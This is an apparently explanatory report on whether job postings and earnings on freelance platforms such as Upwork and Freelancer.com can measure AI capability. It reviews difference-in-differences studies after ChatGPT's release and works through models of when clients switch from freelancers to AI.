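# Online Labor Markets as an Early Indicator of AI Capability

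## What is an online labor market, and what would it have to show to measure AI capability?

An online labor market is a website where clients hire freelancers anywhere to do digital work, either by posting a job for them to bid on or by buying a service at a listed price. Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are well-known examples. The work can be anything a person can do with a computer and an internet connection, such as repairing a website, drawing a logo, translating a manual or typing invoices into a spreadsheet. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that clients posted 1.1 million jobs on Freelancer.com in fiscal 2024 and that the average completed job paid $334. Upwork handles far more money, with a total of $4.0 billion for the year from 785,000 active clients, according to its *Annual Shareholder Report 2025*.

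Since 2022 these clients have been able to use generative AI instead of hiring someone. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out that year, and on November 30 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text). A shop owner who would once have paid someone for forty product descriptions can now ask a chatbot for them. If enough shop owners do this, postings for product descriptions fall. That fall is some evidence of what AI does well enough to be worth using, but it is hard to work out how much it shows.

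### One job, from posting to review

Galdin and Silbert studied fixed-price coding jobs on Freelancer.com with budgets between $30 and $250. The platform keeps a timestamped record of nearly everything that happens to such a job.

First the client writes a post with a title, a short description, some skill tags and an acceptable range for bids. Descriptions averaged 93 words in the sample from before ChatGPT. Counting posts by category and week gives the rawest measure of demand, and the bid range gives a posted budget. Neither involves a transaction, since a client can post a job, collect bids and hire no one.

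Freelancers search the listings and apply with a short proposal and a bid, which is their asking price. The average job before ChatGPT drew about 29 applications. Bids per job can rise because there are fewer jobs for the same number of freelancers, or because applying takes less effort. Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool that writes proposals in April 2023, so a rise since then may not mean that work has become scarcer.

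The platform then ranks the applicants, mostly on reputation, and the client either hires one at an agreed price or hires nobody. The average winning bid in the same sample was $113, compared with $149 for all bids, although the lowest bidder won fewer than a quarter of the awarded jobs. Galdin and Silbert agreed with the platform to keep its hiring rate confidential, but the published totals allow a rough estimate. Payments of about $130 million, at $334 a job, imply about 390,000 completed jobs, or roughly a third of the number posted. Postings and contracts are therefore quite different data series, and a study of one may not match a study of the other.

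Once the work is done, the client pays and both sides leave a rating. These payments make up each freelancer's earnings and most of Upwork's company-wide total, which it calls gross services volume (GSV). GSV also includes memberships, payment processing, currency services, and "Connects", the tokens freelancers buy to bid for work. Spending through Lifted, Upwork's staffing business for large companies, is included too. If freelancers spent more on Connects, GSV would rise without anyone doing extra work.

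What a price shows also depends on the type of contract. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, point out that a fixed-price budget combines the size of a project with the price of its labor. An hourly contract separates the rate from the hours. So when average fixed-price budgets fall, labor may have become cheaper or the jobs may have become smaller, and we can't tell which from the budgets alone. On Freelancer.com, clients posted 2.7 times as many fixed-price jobs as hourly ones between 2021 and 2024.

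Not every researcher has access to all of this data. Galdin and Silbert had the platform's internal database, down to individual clicks. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, instead used the job histories of about 80,000 freelancers, collected from public Upwork profiles in April 2023. That method misses anyone who had already closed an account, and any work won elsewhere. If the people who lost the most work left first, the data would understate the loss.

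Even full access to a platform's data would not show the work that clients completed with AI instead of hiring someone. When a client tries ChatGPT and is happy with the result, they don't post a job, so the platform has no bids or review to record. Its detailed records cover only human work, and the AI's work appears only as missing posts in the job counts.

### Why researchers look here

*Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, contrasts freelance work with ordinary employment to explain why online labor markets are useful for studying AI's effects. An employee answers emails, sits in meetings, manages people and talks to customers, all under one contract that is slow to change. If AI takes over a fifth of that work, the employee probably keeps the job and the employment statistics don't change. A freelance job often covers only one such task, with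 a deadline, a defined product and a written description that a researcher can classify. The contract ends when the job does, so a client who no longer needs the help can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone.

The data also arrive quickly. In their evidence review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) describe such digital traces as "always on", and expect these markets to respond quickly because turnover is high and regulation is light. The speed comes more from the number of freelancers than from how often each one starts a job. The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' data did so only once every two or three months. Platforms record activity continuously, but outsiders usually get data less often. Upwork, for instance, publishes a monthly comparison of new US contracts with the previous month's.

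### Capability, adoption and effects on work

A fall in postings might reflect any of three things that people often confuse. *Capability* is what an AI system can do at a stated level of quality when someone sets it up well, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Adoption* is how much people or firms use it for a task. The *labor-market effect* is what then happens to jobs, hours and pay.

The three can differ widely. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on all of them. Existing ratings put 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations within the theoretical reach of language models, while actual use of Claude covered 33 percent. The 94 percent is uncertain because it rests on judgments about whether a model could speed up a task, rather than tests on each task. Among workers in the most exposed occupations across the economy,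 unemployment had not systematically risen. Denmark is a similar case. Research by Humlum and Vestergaard, described in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to employment records. Most employers were encouraging staff to use chatbots, but the estimates ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1 percent.

Other instruments measure only the last of the three. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard of labor-market conditions by AI exposure and worker age. The dashboard is useful for anyone worried about young workers, but it provides little direct evidence of what a model can do.

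Each freelance posting is a decision to buy human work, so a new AI capability affects the number of postings only if clients know about it, try it and find it cheaper than hiring. The point at which that happens is the switching threshold. A drop in postings caused by AI is therefore stronger evidence about capability than a steady count. If AI caused a drop in postings for logos, it could make at least some logos well enough for those clients. If postings hold steady, AI may be bad at logos, or clients may not have noticed that it is good at them.

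Whether an indicator is "early" also depends on what it is meant to indicate. Economists call a series *leading* if it moves before the thing it is meant to track, *coincident* if it moves at the same time and *lagging* if it moves afterwards. Upwork has called the freelance economy "a leading indicator for the broader labor market", and Upwork (2026) makes a similar claim for freelancers' earnings and behavior. Both claims are about jobs, and they may well be right, though Upwork's annual report mentions using its research institute's findings in marketing. But the same postings can hardly lead AI capability, because clients cannot switch to a tool that does not yet exist, so they are at best a coincident indicator of capability and more likely a lagging one.

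Postings could still be an early indicator in a weaker sense, since clients might discover that AI can do a job before any evaluator has built a benchmark (a fixed set of scored test tasks) for it. But some data series could show the change late. Upwork counts a client as active after any spending in the previous twelve months, so a client who switched to AI in January can stay in the count for most of a year.

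### What a capability measure would need

To be valid, the measure should change when AI capability changes, but not when only interest rates or platform fees do. It also needs task detail, because "writing" covers both a slogan and a grant application. Finer sorting is possible, since Chin and colleagues grouped more than 3,000 activity descriptions into over 400 standardized tasks. The measure must be timely because developers replace their models every few months. It also needs a known error so that a user can tell a real change from noise. Anthropic gives a figure of this kind for its unemployment comparison, which could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point or more in the exposed group.

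Validity is the hardest of these, and researchers usually approach it by comparing work that AI should affect with work that it should not. They sort the two using *exposure scores*, which rate how much of a job AI could in principle do or speed up. One widely used scale, from Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, rates a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, so a job with half its time spent on tasks rated 1, 30 percent on tasks rated 0.5 and the rest on tasks rated 0 scores 0.65.

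Raters can be AI specialists, workers or language models, while other researchers compare task descriptions with the text of patents. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that all of these approaches share several weaknesses. The scores are based on how work is done today, though a new technology may eliminate a task altogether. They leave out costs and the likelihood of adoption. They are also opinions, which go out of date, and researchers disagree on whether a high score means that a job will disappear or only change.

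Judgments about which occupations are exposed to AI can age more than people expect. Hui and colleagues expected the first AI tools to have little or no direct effect on data entry, so it could serve as comparison work. By March 2026, Anthropic listed data entry keyers among the ten most exposed occupations, with 67 percent coverage. Exposure scores are also guesses about what AI can do, so using them to choose the exposed group builds part of the answer into a market measure of AI capability.

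With the groups chosen, the usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in the exposed group with the change in the less exposed group over the same period. Suppose monthly postings moved like this around the release of an AI tool:

| Type of work | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposed | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.70 |
| Comparison | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |

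Exposed postings fell by 30 percent, from 10,000 to 7,000, while comparison postings fell by 10 percent. If exposed postings would also have fallen by 10 percent without the tool, there would have been 9,000 of them. The actual 7,000 is 22 percent lower (1 − 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.22), and that is the estimated effect of the tool.

That calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed alike if the tool had not appeared. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe what would have happened to the exposed group without the tool. Instead, they check whether the groups changed alike before it appeared. Similar earlier trends support the assumption but don't prove it, because something else may have affected the groups differently afterwards. Researchers also have to choose whether "alike" means the same percentage change or the same change in the number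 of postings. If each group would have lost 500 postings, instead of 10 percent, the expected number is 9,500 and the estimated fall is 26 percent.

Estimates for narrower tasks are less precise because they rest on fewer postings. If postings arrive independently, the 95 percent interval around the estimated 22 percent fall is about 18 to 26 percent, allowing for chance alone. If every count were 100 times smaller, as might happen on moving from a broad category to one narrow task, the estimate would still be 22 percent, but the interval would run from a 53 percent fall to a 29 percent rise. Neither interval allows for a failure of the parallel trends assumption. A 22 percent fall also does not mean that AI can do 22 percent of the jobs, since some clients will have kept hiring out of habit for jobs AI could do.

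### A small and unusual market

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that online labor markets cover only a small segment of the labor market and largely leave out what happens inside teams and firms. Upwork estimates that the freelance economy earns $1.5 trillion a year, and its own $4.0 billion of GSV is about a quarter of one percent of that.

Upwork's mix of workers and jobs is also unusual. Clients in the United States accounted for 71 percent of its GSV in 2025, but freelancers there accounted for only 25 percent, so much of the work goes to people abroad whose rates may be well below American ones. Chin and colleagues find that graphic, editorial and presentation design made up about a tenth of Upwork's postings in the first half of 2026, and video and animation another tenth. Content writing made up only about 1.3 percent of postings, compared with 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations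 they sampled. They say that neither dataset represents the whole labor market.

This is a serious defect in an estimate of how many jobs AI will affect. It matters less for a capability measure, since a test of whether AI can edit video does not need a representative sample of the workforce. But a capability measure does have to account for how jobs get onto these platforms. A client has to be able to describe the work in a hundred words or so and hand it to a stranger, and such work is also comparatively easy to hand to a machine. Brookings makes much the same point, calling well-defined freelance jobs arguably more open to substitution by AI. An evaluator who took AI's success on these jobs as typical of its performance on professional work would probably overrate it.

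## Why would demand for freelancers change when AI improves?

A client who wants a web page translated can post the job for freelancers straight away, or try a chatbot first and post the job only if the result is poor. A better chatbot makes trying it first more attractive, but so does a cheaper chatbot or a more expensive translator. Demand for freelancers can therefore change even when AI capability has not.

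### The client's choice

Hiring a freelancer costs the price of the job, *w*, plus the value of the client's time spent finding and managing the person, *m*. Trying AI costs *a* for using the tool and *t* for checking what it produces. If the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the client must still hire someone with probability 1 − *q*. The expected cost of trying AI first is therefore

a + t + (1 − q)(w + m).

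Hiring at once costs w + m. Subtracting one from the other, trying AI first is cheaper when

q > (a + t) / (w + m).

The right-hand side is the switching threshold. If hiring a freelancer for a job costs $120 in total and trying AI costs $30, mostly for the client's time spent checking, the threshold is 30/120, or 25 percent. The client should then try AI first even if it fails on seven jobs out of ten. If hiring costs only $20 and trying AI costs $16, the threshold is 80 percent. Tidying a short list of addresses might be like this, since finding the mistakes takes almost as long as doing the work.

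Here is what happens to 100 jobs of each kind as the AI improves, if every client faces the same costs and knows the success rate:

| AI success rate | Cost of trying AI first, $120 job | Jobs still posted | Cost of trying AI first, $20 job | Jobs still posted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | $126 | 100 | $32 | 100 |
| 40% | $102 | 60 | $28 | 100 |
| 70% | $66 | 30 | $22 | 100 |
| 90% | $42 | 10 | $18 | 10 |

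In the market for $20 jobs, clients post as many jobs when the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time as they did when it succeeded 20 percent of the time. In the market for $120 jobs, the number of postings stays the same until the success rate reaches 25 percent, and then a quarter of them disappear at once. Real clients have different costs, so they would switch at different times and postings would fall more gradually.

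That also makes it hard to infer AI's success rate from the drop in postings, because very different AI systems could produce the same drop. If postings drop by 20 percent, perhaps 80 percent of clients now try AI first and it works a quarter of the time, or perhaps a quarter of clients try it first and it works 80 percent of the time. If AI caused the whole drop and clients judge the results correctly, we can still conclude that AI did at least 20 of every 100 jobs well enough for the clients who wanted them done.

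Demand can also change without any change in AI capability. Suppose an AI succeeds on 20 percent of the $120 jobs, which is too low for clients to bother with. If a new version of the product shows the original text beside the translation, and this cuts the cost of a try from $30 to $12, the threshold drops to 10 percent and clients start using the AI, even though the underlying model is no better at translating. If a try still cost $30 but higher platform fees raised the cost of hiring from $120 to $160, the effect would be similar, because the threshold would drop to just under 19 percent.

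*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, uses much the same calculation. It estimates the savings when an expert tries a model, reviews the output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory and finally does the task alone if nothing works. Reviewing and redoing the work greatly reduces the savings. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts on these tasks, but *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that *GDPval*'s own figure for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster once an expert reviews the work and redoes the failures.

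Lijo also calculates that review time alone would limit GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, even if the model never failed. If trying the model and reviewing its output takes 1/3.6 of the time needed to do the task by hand, or about 28 percent, then trying it first saves time only when it succeeds on more than about 28 percent of tasks.

### Missed mistakes and late work

The threshold formula assumes that checking catches every failure and that delay costs nothing. If a failed attempt makes the job late, and being late costs the client $30, the threshold for the $120 job becomes (30 + 30)/(120 + 30), or 40 percent. Clients with urgent work should therefore be slower to switch, though hiring also takes time, and some of them will be drawn to the chatbot mainly by its speed.

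Missed failures are a bigger problem for anyone using postings to measure capability. Suppose the AI succeeds on 20 percent of jobs, but the client fails to notice a quarter of its failures. The AI's success rate then appears to the client to be 20 + 80/4 = 40 percent, which is above the 25 percent threshold. Postings fall by 40 percent, but the AI did half of the missing jobs badly, so the minimum from the last section no longer holds.

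Lijo models a client checking an AI's work as a search for a mistake, in which each extra minute is less likely to turn one up. In this model, checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below a certain level. That level is the average time needed to find a mistake, divided by the extra time lost if the mistake is missed rather than caught and fixed. If finding a mistake takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the level is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If missing it wastes only 35 minutes, the level is 5/25, or 20 percent.

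A client with little at stake can sensibly accept an AI's work without looking at it closely, even if the AI is wrong 15 percent of the time. Because the work then needs almost no checking, the switching threshold falls. Cheap jobs therefore don't always have high thresholds, since the threshold depends on whether anyone minds the mistakes.

Clients may also trust AI more than they should. Lijo tested this by having a language model check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewing model was told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it actually did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. A language model following a prompt is weak evidence about how a shop owner behaves, but the result fits the worry that persuasive advertising could reduce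 job postings about as much as a better model could.

### Cheap labor can hide capability

When freelancers cost less, an AI must succeed more often before switching to it saves money. An AI that succeeds on half of its attempts, at $16 each, is worth using when a freelancer costs $120 but not when one costs $20, even though its capability is the same in both cases. This matters on Upwork, where an hour an American client spends checking the AI's output may cost far more than an hour of a foreign freelancer's work.

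Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, makes a broader version of this argument from a study of freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya. He surveyed 52 of them and interviewed 20, mostly in the first half of 2024. Latif argues that low wages weaken the case for automation because the savings may not justify the setup costs and the risk of errors, so automation's effects will be slow to appear in much of the gig economy. The study has no data on clients' costs to test this argument. Setup costs are also a bigger obstacle for a company automating its customer service than for a client with a chatbot subscription. For the client with the subscription, the time spent checking the output probably keeps the threshold high.

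The interviews give mixed evidence. One worker, whom Latif calls Sierra, did customer support for an American firm that automated its replies to customers even though it already had cheap remote staff. The firm moved her to the requests that the AI could only log. Another, a web developer called Theo, described clients who tried AI for writing, found problems with the quality and again needed a person to edit or write the content. His account is close to the threshold model, except that clients had to try the AI to learn its success rate.

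Latif also scored how vulnerable four kinds of freelance work should be to AI. He used GPT-4 to rate the tasks in each on features such as how easily they split into separate pieces, corrected the ratings using his fieldwork, and combined them into one number. Writing scored as the least vulnerable, at 0.05 on a scale from −1 to +1, and web and software development as the most, at 0.37. But the writers he surveyed were the most worried about losing work to AI, averaging 2.44 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.00 for the developers. That could be chance, since there were only 41 responses across the four groups. The writers may also have known something the scores didn't reflect, since their clients had already begun trying ChatGPT.

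### Freelancers use AI too

Freelancers, like clients, have access to AI. If it lets them finish jobs sooner, competition may push their prices down. The effect on demand depends on the *price elasticity*, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of jobs rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose prices fall by 30 percent and the elasticity is 1.5. Clients buy about 71 percent more jobs, since 0.7 to the power of −1.5 is about 1.71, and total spending rises by about 20 percent, since 0.7 × 1.71 is about 1.20. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, the number of jobs rises by about 20 percent and spending falls by about 16 percent. The same AI could produce either result, depending on the type of work. The elasticity might be high for advertising images, because a client who can afford ten versions will test ten, and low for company logos, because most businesses need only one.

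Spending would therefore rise in one market and fall in the other after the same gain in capability. Job counts would rise in both, whereas they fall when clients replace freelancers with AI. When both effects occur at once, they can cancel out, so job counts could stay flat even if the way people do the work has changed a lot.

There is some evidence that freelancers see prices falling in this way. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelancers, and thirteen were in both groups. One said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now doing it for one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then AI along with template sites such as Canva. Only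 three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged.

Another of Hasan's interviewees said that clients offer her less and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." The threshold model can be used to estimate how far a freelancer's price would have to fall. Hiring at once is cheaper only while w + m is below (a + t)/q. If a try costs $30 and the AI succeeds half the time, the total cost of hiring has to be below $60. If finding and managing someone costs $20, a freelancer who used to charge $100 has to charge less than $40 to keep the client from trying AI first. A freelancer who does so still gets the job, so the improvement in AI lowers the price but doesn't change the number of postings.

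The *q* in that calculation is the client's belief about how often the AI would succeed, and Hasan notes that the client in this case did not have to use the AI to ask for a discount. If she believed it would succeed half the time when it really succeeds a fifth of the time, she would demand the same discount as if her belief were correct. Prices may therefore change in response to a claim about AI capability before anyone has tested it.

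AI can also do part of a job. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 or 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. These attempts are failures under the threshold model, because the client still hires. A count of job postings includes these jobs like any others, even though AI has done more than half the work.

### AI as a help and then a replacement

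Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, propose one theory to explain why some freelancers gain from AI and others lose to it. In their theory, each improvement in AI at first brings more work to freelancers in an occupation. After AI reaches a certain level, which they call the inflection point, each improvement takes work away from freelancers in that same occupation.

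In one economic model, a fixed number of freelancers sell the same service. Each decides how many jobs to take on, knowing that the price falls as the total number taken on by all of them rises (economists call this Cournot competition). AI can do some share of the tasks in a job. As that share grows, each job takes the freelancer less work, but the market also shrinks because more clients use AI instead of hiring. The market shrinks faster as AI gets better, because users recommend the tools to one another and companies build products around them.

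The number of jobs each freelancer does is proportional to the gap between the most that any client would pay and what a job costs the freelancer. Suppose a job costs $60 without AI, and this cost falls in proportion to the share of tasks AI can do. Suppose also that the most a client would pay is $200 without AI, and falls by $100 times the square of that share:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most a client would pay | Freelancer's cost | Gap |
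|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $200 | $60 | $140 |
| 30% | $191 | $42 | $149 |
| 60% | $164 | $24 | $140 |
| 80% | $136 | $12 | $124 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $100 |

The inflection point here comes when AI can do 30 percent of the tasks. Between 30 and 60 percent, every improvement in AI reduces freelancers' work, but they still have more than they had without AI. A before-and-after study would therefore show that AI had helped them, and would show harm only once AI could do more than 60 percent of the tasks. The price of a job falls throughout, because the market's top price and the freelancer's cost both fall, so an evaluator can't use a falling price to tell which stage an occupation has reached.

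### The test on translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues chose translation and web development, where they expected opposite results. Language models were already good at translation. ChatGPT could help with parts of web development, which combines coding, debugging, planning and design, but it could not finish a project alone. For comparison, they used construction design, which ranked among the least affected fields in earlier exposure scores.

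Qiao and colleagues used public work histories from a large freelance platform, which they don't name. The data covered 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers from May 2022 to October 2023, excluding the two months around ChatGPT's release. They matched translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs. This left 2,276 people in the translation comparison and 3,139 in the web development comparison. They then applied difference-in-differences to the matched groups.

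In the working-paper version, translators' jobs fell by 9.0 percent and their earnings by 29.7 percent relative to construction designers, the comparison group. Web developers' jobs rose by 6.4 percent and their earnings by 66.5 percent. Both groups had followed trends similar to those of construction designers in the six months before the release. When the comparison group was built differently, translators' jobs fell by about 5 percent and web developers' jobs rose by about 4 percent.

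The directions of these estimates are more believable than their sizes. If web developers earned 66.5 percent more from 6.4 percent more jobs, their earnings per job rose by over half, but the theory predicts that prices fall. The statistical method probably explains the mismatch. Freelancers on this platform had no job in their main field in about four-fifths of the months in the data. Qiao and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of earnings, and zero has no logarithm, so they presumably added one dollar to every figure first, a common fix. On that scale, going from no work to one $300 job counts for about eight times as much as doubling one's income. The earnings estimates therefore mostly reflect whether a freelancer found any work in a given month, and the percentages don't describe a typical change in income.

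The job estimates have a milder form of the same problem. In business writing, the estimated number of jobs per freelancer fell by about 8 percent, but when Qiao and colleagues counted all the jobs filled in that market each week, they found a fall of about 24 percent. They could not make the same count for translation or web development because the platform limited how many records they could retrieve.

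The gains for web developers are also somewhat doubtful. Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis on eleven more markets, and across all thirteen they found losses in only three (translation, business writing, and language tutoring and interpretation) and gains in the other ten. The largest gain in jobs was about 24 percent, in photography, and it is hard to see how a text chatbot could have caused that. It seems more likely that construction design, the comparison market, did badly in 2023 for unrelated reasons, which would make other markets, including web development, look healthier by comparison. The same problem would mean that the fall in translation was underestimated, so that finding is more reliable.

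### Does the theory predict anything in advance?

The theory predicts that once AI has passed the inflection point and freelancers are losing work, a better AI will not bring the work back. Qiao and colleagues tested this with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, estimating the effect of the original ChatGPT and then the additional effect of the upgrade. None of the thirteen markets went from a loss to a gain.

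This test is weaker than it sounds, because only the three markets that lost work the first time could have failed it. All three lost more after GPT-4, which would happen one time in eight if each market were equally likely to gain or lose work the second time. In language tutoring, neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. And if clients were still getting used to the first ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, their delayed reaction would look like an effect of GPT-4. Qiao and colleagues suggest that employers needed time to work out whether ChatGPT could replace translators.

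Four markets went from a gain to a loss, and Qiao and colleagues infer that AI had probably passed the inflection point in those markets with GPT-4. The estimated loss for contract law was half a percent, and only the estimates for information security and financial planning were statistically significant even at the lenient 10 percent level. The numerical example shows that a gain after the first release also doesn't establish that AI was still below the inflection point.

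The larger difficulty for an evaluator is that nobody knows where the inflection point is until work starts to disappear. Its position depends on how quickly clients leave as AI improves, which no benchmark measures. People could have expected translation to suffer and web development not to without the theory, because that expectation came from what they already knew about language models. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory makes no quantitative predictions. The theory also assumes that better AI can only shrink the market, but lost work could come back if AI leads people to start software projects that they then pay someone to finish, as Hasan's web developer described.

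The theory predicts that any gains for web developers will eventually reverse, but not when. Theo, the developer in Latif's study, said in March 2024 that AI was making everything easier. By the end of September he was struggling to find web and software jobs and was considering a move into video editing and marketing. This could be the inflection point, or it could be ordinary variation, since he had also told Latif that freelancers can have plenty of work one day and then none for three months.

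## Did clients post fewer jobs after ChatGPT and image generators appeared?

After ChatGPT's release, postings for writing jobs on freelance platforms clearly fell relative to postings for other kinds of work. The evidence on coding and design is less consistent. The evidence comes mainly from three large studies that counted job postings, whereas Qiao and colleagues and Hui and colleagues mostly tracked individual freelancers' work histories. A freelancer can lose work to a rival, but a drop in postings means clients are looking for less help, at least on that platform.

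### Writing, coding and images

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied about 1.4 million jobs that clients posted on a large, unnamed global platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Every post carried skill tags such as "Excel" or "ghostwriting". An algorithm grouped tags that often appeared together, and each job went into the group that matched most of its tags. This produced 42 groups, and the main analysis used eight of the larger ones. The researchers classed writing, engineering, and software, app and web development as "automation-prone" work, and graphic design and 3D modeling as image work. They used data entry, audio services and video services as the comparison.

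They then counted the fixed-price jobs in each group, week by week, for each of 61 countries, and applied difference-in-differences. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, automation-prone postings fell by 21 percent relative to the comparison groups. Three other statistical methods gave falls of between 16 and 21 percent. The results for each type of work vary more:

| Type of work | Main estimate of the fall | Range across four methods |
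|---|---:|---:|
| Writing | 30% | 21–32% |
| Software, app and web development | 21% | 15–21% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8–21% |
| Graphic design | 18% | 12–18% |
| 3D modeling | 16% | 3–16% |

Job posts for writing fell further than those for software or engineering by every method. Whether software or engineering fell further depends on the method, partly because engineering is a small group. Before ChatGPT, 48 percent of the weekly counts of engineering posts in individual countries were zero, and logarithms handle zeros badly. By the one method designed for counts, engineering posts fell 21 percent, more than software posts.

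Demirci and colleagues measured the change in postings for image work from July 20, 2022, when the first of three image generators opened to the public. Postings fell by 17 percent over the following year. ChatGPT was released partway through that year, so they also ran the analysis only up to its release and found a fall of 13 percent.

The result for graphic design is plausible, since that group included logos and illustrations. The result for 3D modeling is harder to interpret as a sign of what AI could do. Its most common tags included AutoCAD, building architecture and Solidworks, and a client who needs a design file for a builder can't use a picture from Midjourney. Some clients may have wanted only a picture of a building. But one of the four methods found almost no fall in 3D modeling posts, and a slight rise when the analysis stopped at ChatGPT's release.

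The ChatGPT result held up in several checks. When Demirci and colleagues ran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they found a fall of about 7 percent, which could easily be chance. Postings for hourly jobs fell by about 14 percent. The fall was 25 percent when they added up postings across countries, giving large countries more weight, and 31 percent when they used jobs requiring someone to be physically present as the comparison. However, they calculated the standard errors from only six groups of jobs, which tends to make them too small.

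### The comparison groups shrank too

Job postings were falling in nearly every part of this platform. Based on Demirci and colleagues' before-and-after averages, the typical weekly number of postings fell by about 39 percent in writing, 30 percent in software and 21 percent in engineering. But it also fell by about 21 percent in data entry, and by 7 percent in both audio and video.

The estimated size of the effect depends a lot on the comparison group. Relative to data entry alone, job posts for writing fell by 22 percent, software by 11 percent and engineering not at all. Relative to audio and video, the falls were 34, 25 and 16 percent, so writing fell substantially either way. Data entry had the lowest exposure score of the six types of work in the ChatGPT analysis, but Anthropic now lists it among the most exposed occupations. If ChatGPT was already reducing data entry jobs in 2023,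 audio and video are the better comparison and the headline figure of 21 percent is too low. But demand for office work of all kinds may have been falling for some other reason, in which case data entry is the better comparison and 21 percent is too high.

Demirci and colleagues also tried to link the declines to ChatGPT using Google searches that paired its name with a type of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Postings fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of extra search interest. They treat the searches as a measure of whether people knew that ChatGPT might do the work, which is closer to adoption than to capability. The evidence is thin because it covers only six types of work, and writing ranked highest for both searches and lost postings, so the result adds little to the finding that writing fell furthest. Freelancers, not just clients, may also have made some of the searches.

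### A finer sorting of jobs

*Writing* is a broad label, and a chatbot may be good at one kind of writing and bad at another. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) looked more closely, collecting over 3 million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 on a US-based platform that asked to remain anonymous.

The researchers put the words "Expert in" before each job's list of skills, and a small language model turned each phrase into 384 numbers, with similar numbers for phrases with similar meanings. A second program then looked for dense groups of similar jobs. This method handles changes in the tags better than counting which tags appear together. For example, the platform replaced the tag "news writing style" with "news writing", and the language model can give the two similar numbers. The program found 286 groups, which the researchers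 merged into 116 because some of the smaller ones appeared or vanished whenever the platform renamed a skill.

Each group then got one of three labels. Work was *substitutable* if someone without expertise could use a language model to do it about as well as an expert. It was *complementary* if it still needed an expert but the model could at least halve the expert's time. Everything else was *unaffected*. Two of the researchers labeled the groups by hand and picked out 55 they were confident about. They used these to develop instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which then labeled all the groups. GPT-4o agreed with them on 93 percent of the 55, but this overstates its accuracy because they had chosen instructions that did well on those same 55. After a manual review, 12 of the 116 final groups were substitutable, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected.

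They did this in 2024 while trying to consider only what ChatGPT could do at its release. By then, studies had reported that writing and translation were losing work. That knowledge is hard for a person to ignore, and perhaps for GPT-4o too, so the labels are probably not based on ChatGPT's capabilities alone.

Postings for substitutable work, nearly all of it writing and translation, fell by about a quarter relative to unaffected work. Postings for complementary work, which included much of the coding, did not change significantly overall. Postings for all three types of work had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, and the estimates barely changed when adjusted for seasonal changes or for permanent differences between groups.

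Most of that relative fall was a lack of growth rather than an actual drop in postings. If a typical group in each category had 100 postings before ChatGPT, the estimates imply about 117 afterwards for unaffected work and 89 for substitutable work. The 89 is 24 percent below 117, but only 11 percent below the original 100. When Teutloff and colleagues counted all the postings for substitutable work together, they found a fall of 7 percent.

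Some narrow groups changed far more. Relative to unaffected work, postings fell by 59 percent for "About Us" pages, 52 percent for real estate writing, and 23 percent for translation between Western European languages. An early chatbot could plausibly do these tasks. An "About Us" page, for example, is short and formulaic, and the client can check it quickly because they already know the facts.

### Short jobs and beginners

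Clients on this platform state how long they expect a job to last. Postings for substitutable jobs expected to take up to three weeks fell by about 25 percent. The estimated declines for longer substitutable jobs were 13 percent for three to nine weeks, 11 percent for nine to 18 weeks and 6 percent for 18 to 52 weeks, but any of these three could be due to chance.

One explanation is that a short job is often a single piece of text, which a chatbot can produce. A year of work for the same client probably also involves planning, interviews and revisions, and writing well isn't enough for a chatbot to take over all of that. If so, the length of a job would be a useful clue to how much of it AI can do. But clients who hire a writer for a year also post less often than clients who hire one for a week, so a switch to AI would take longer to appear in their postings. The margins of error are also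 wide, so the difference between short and long jobs might be smaller than it looks.

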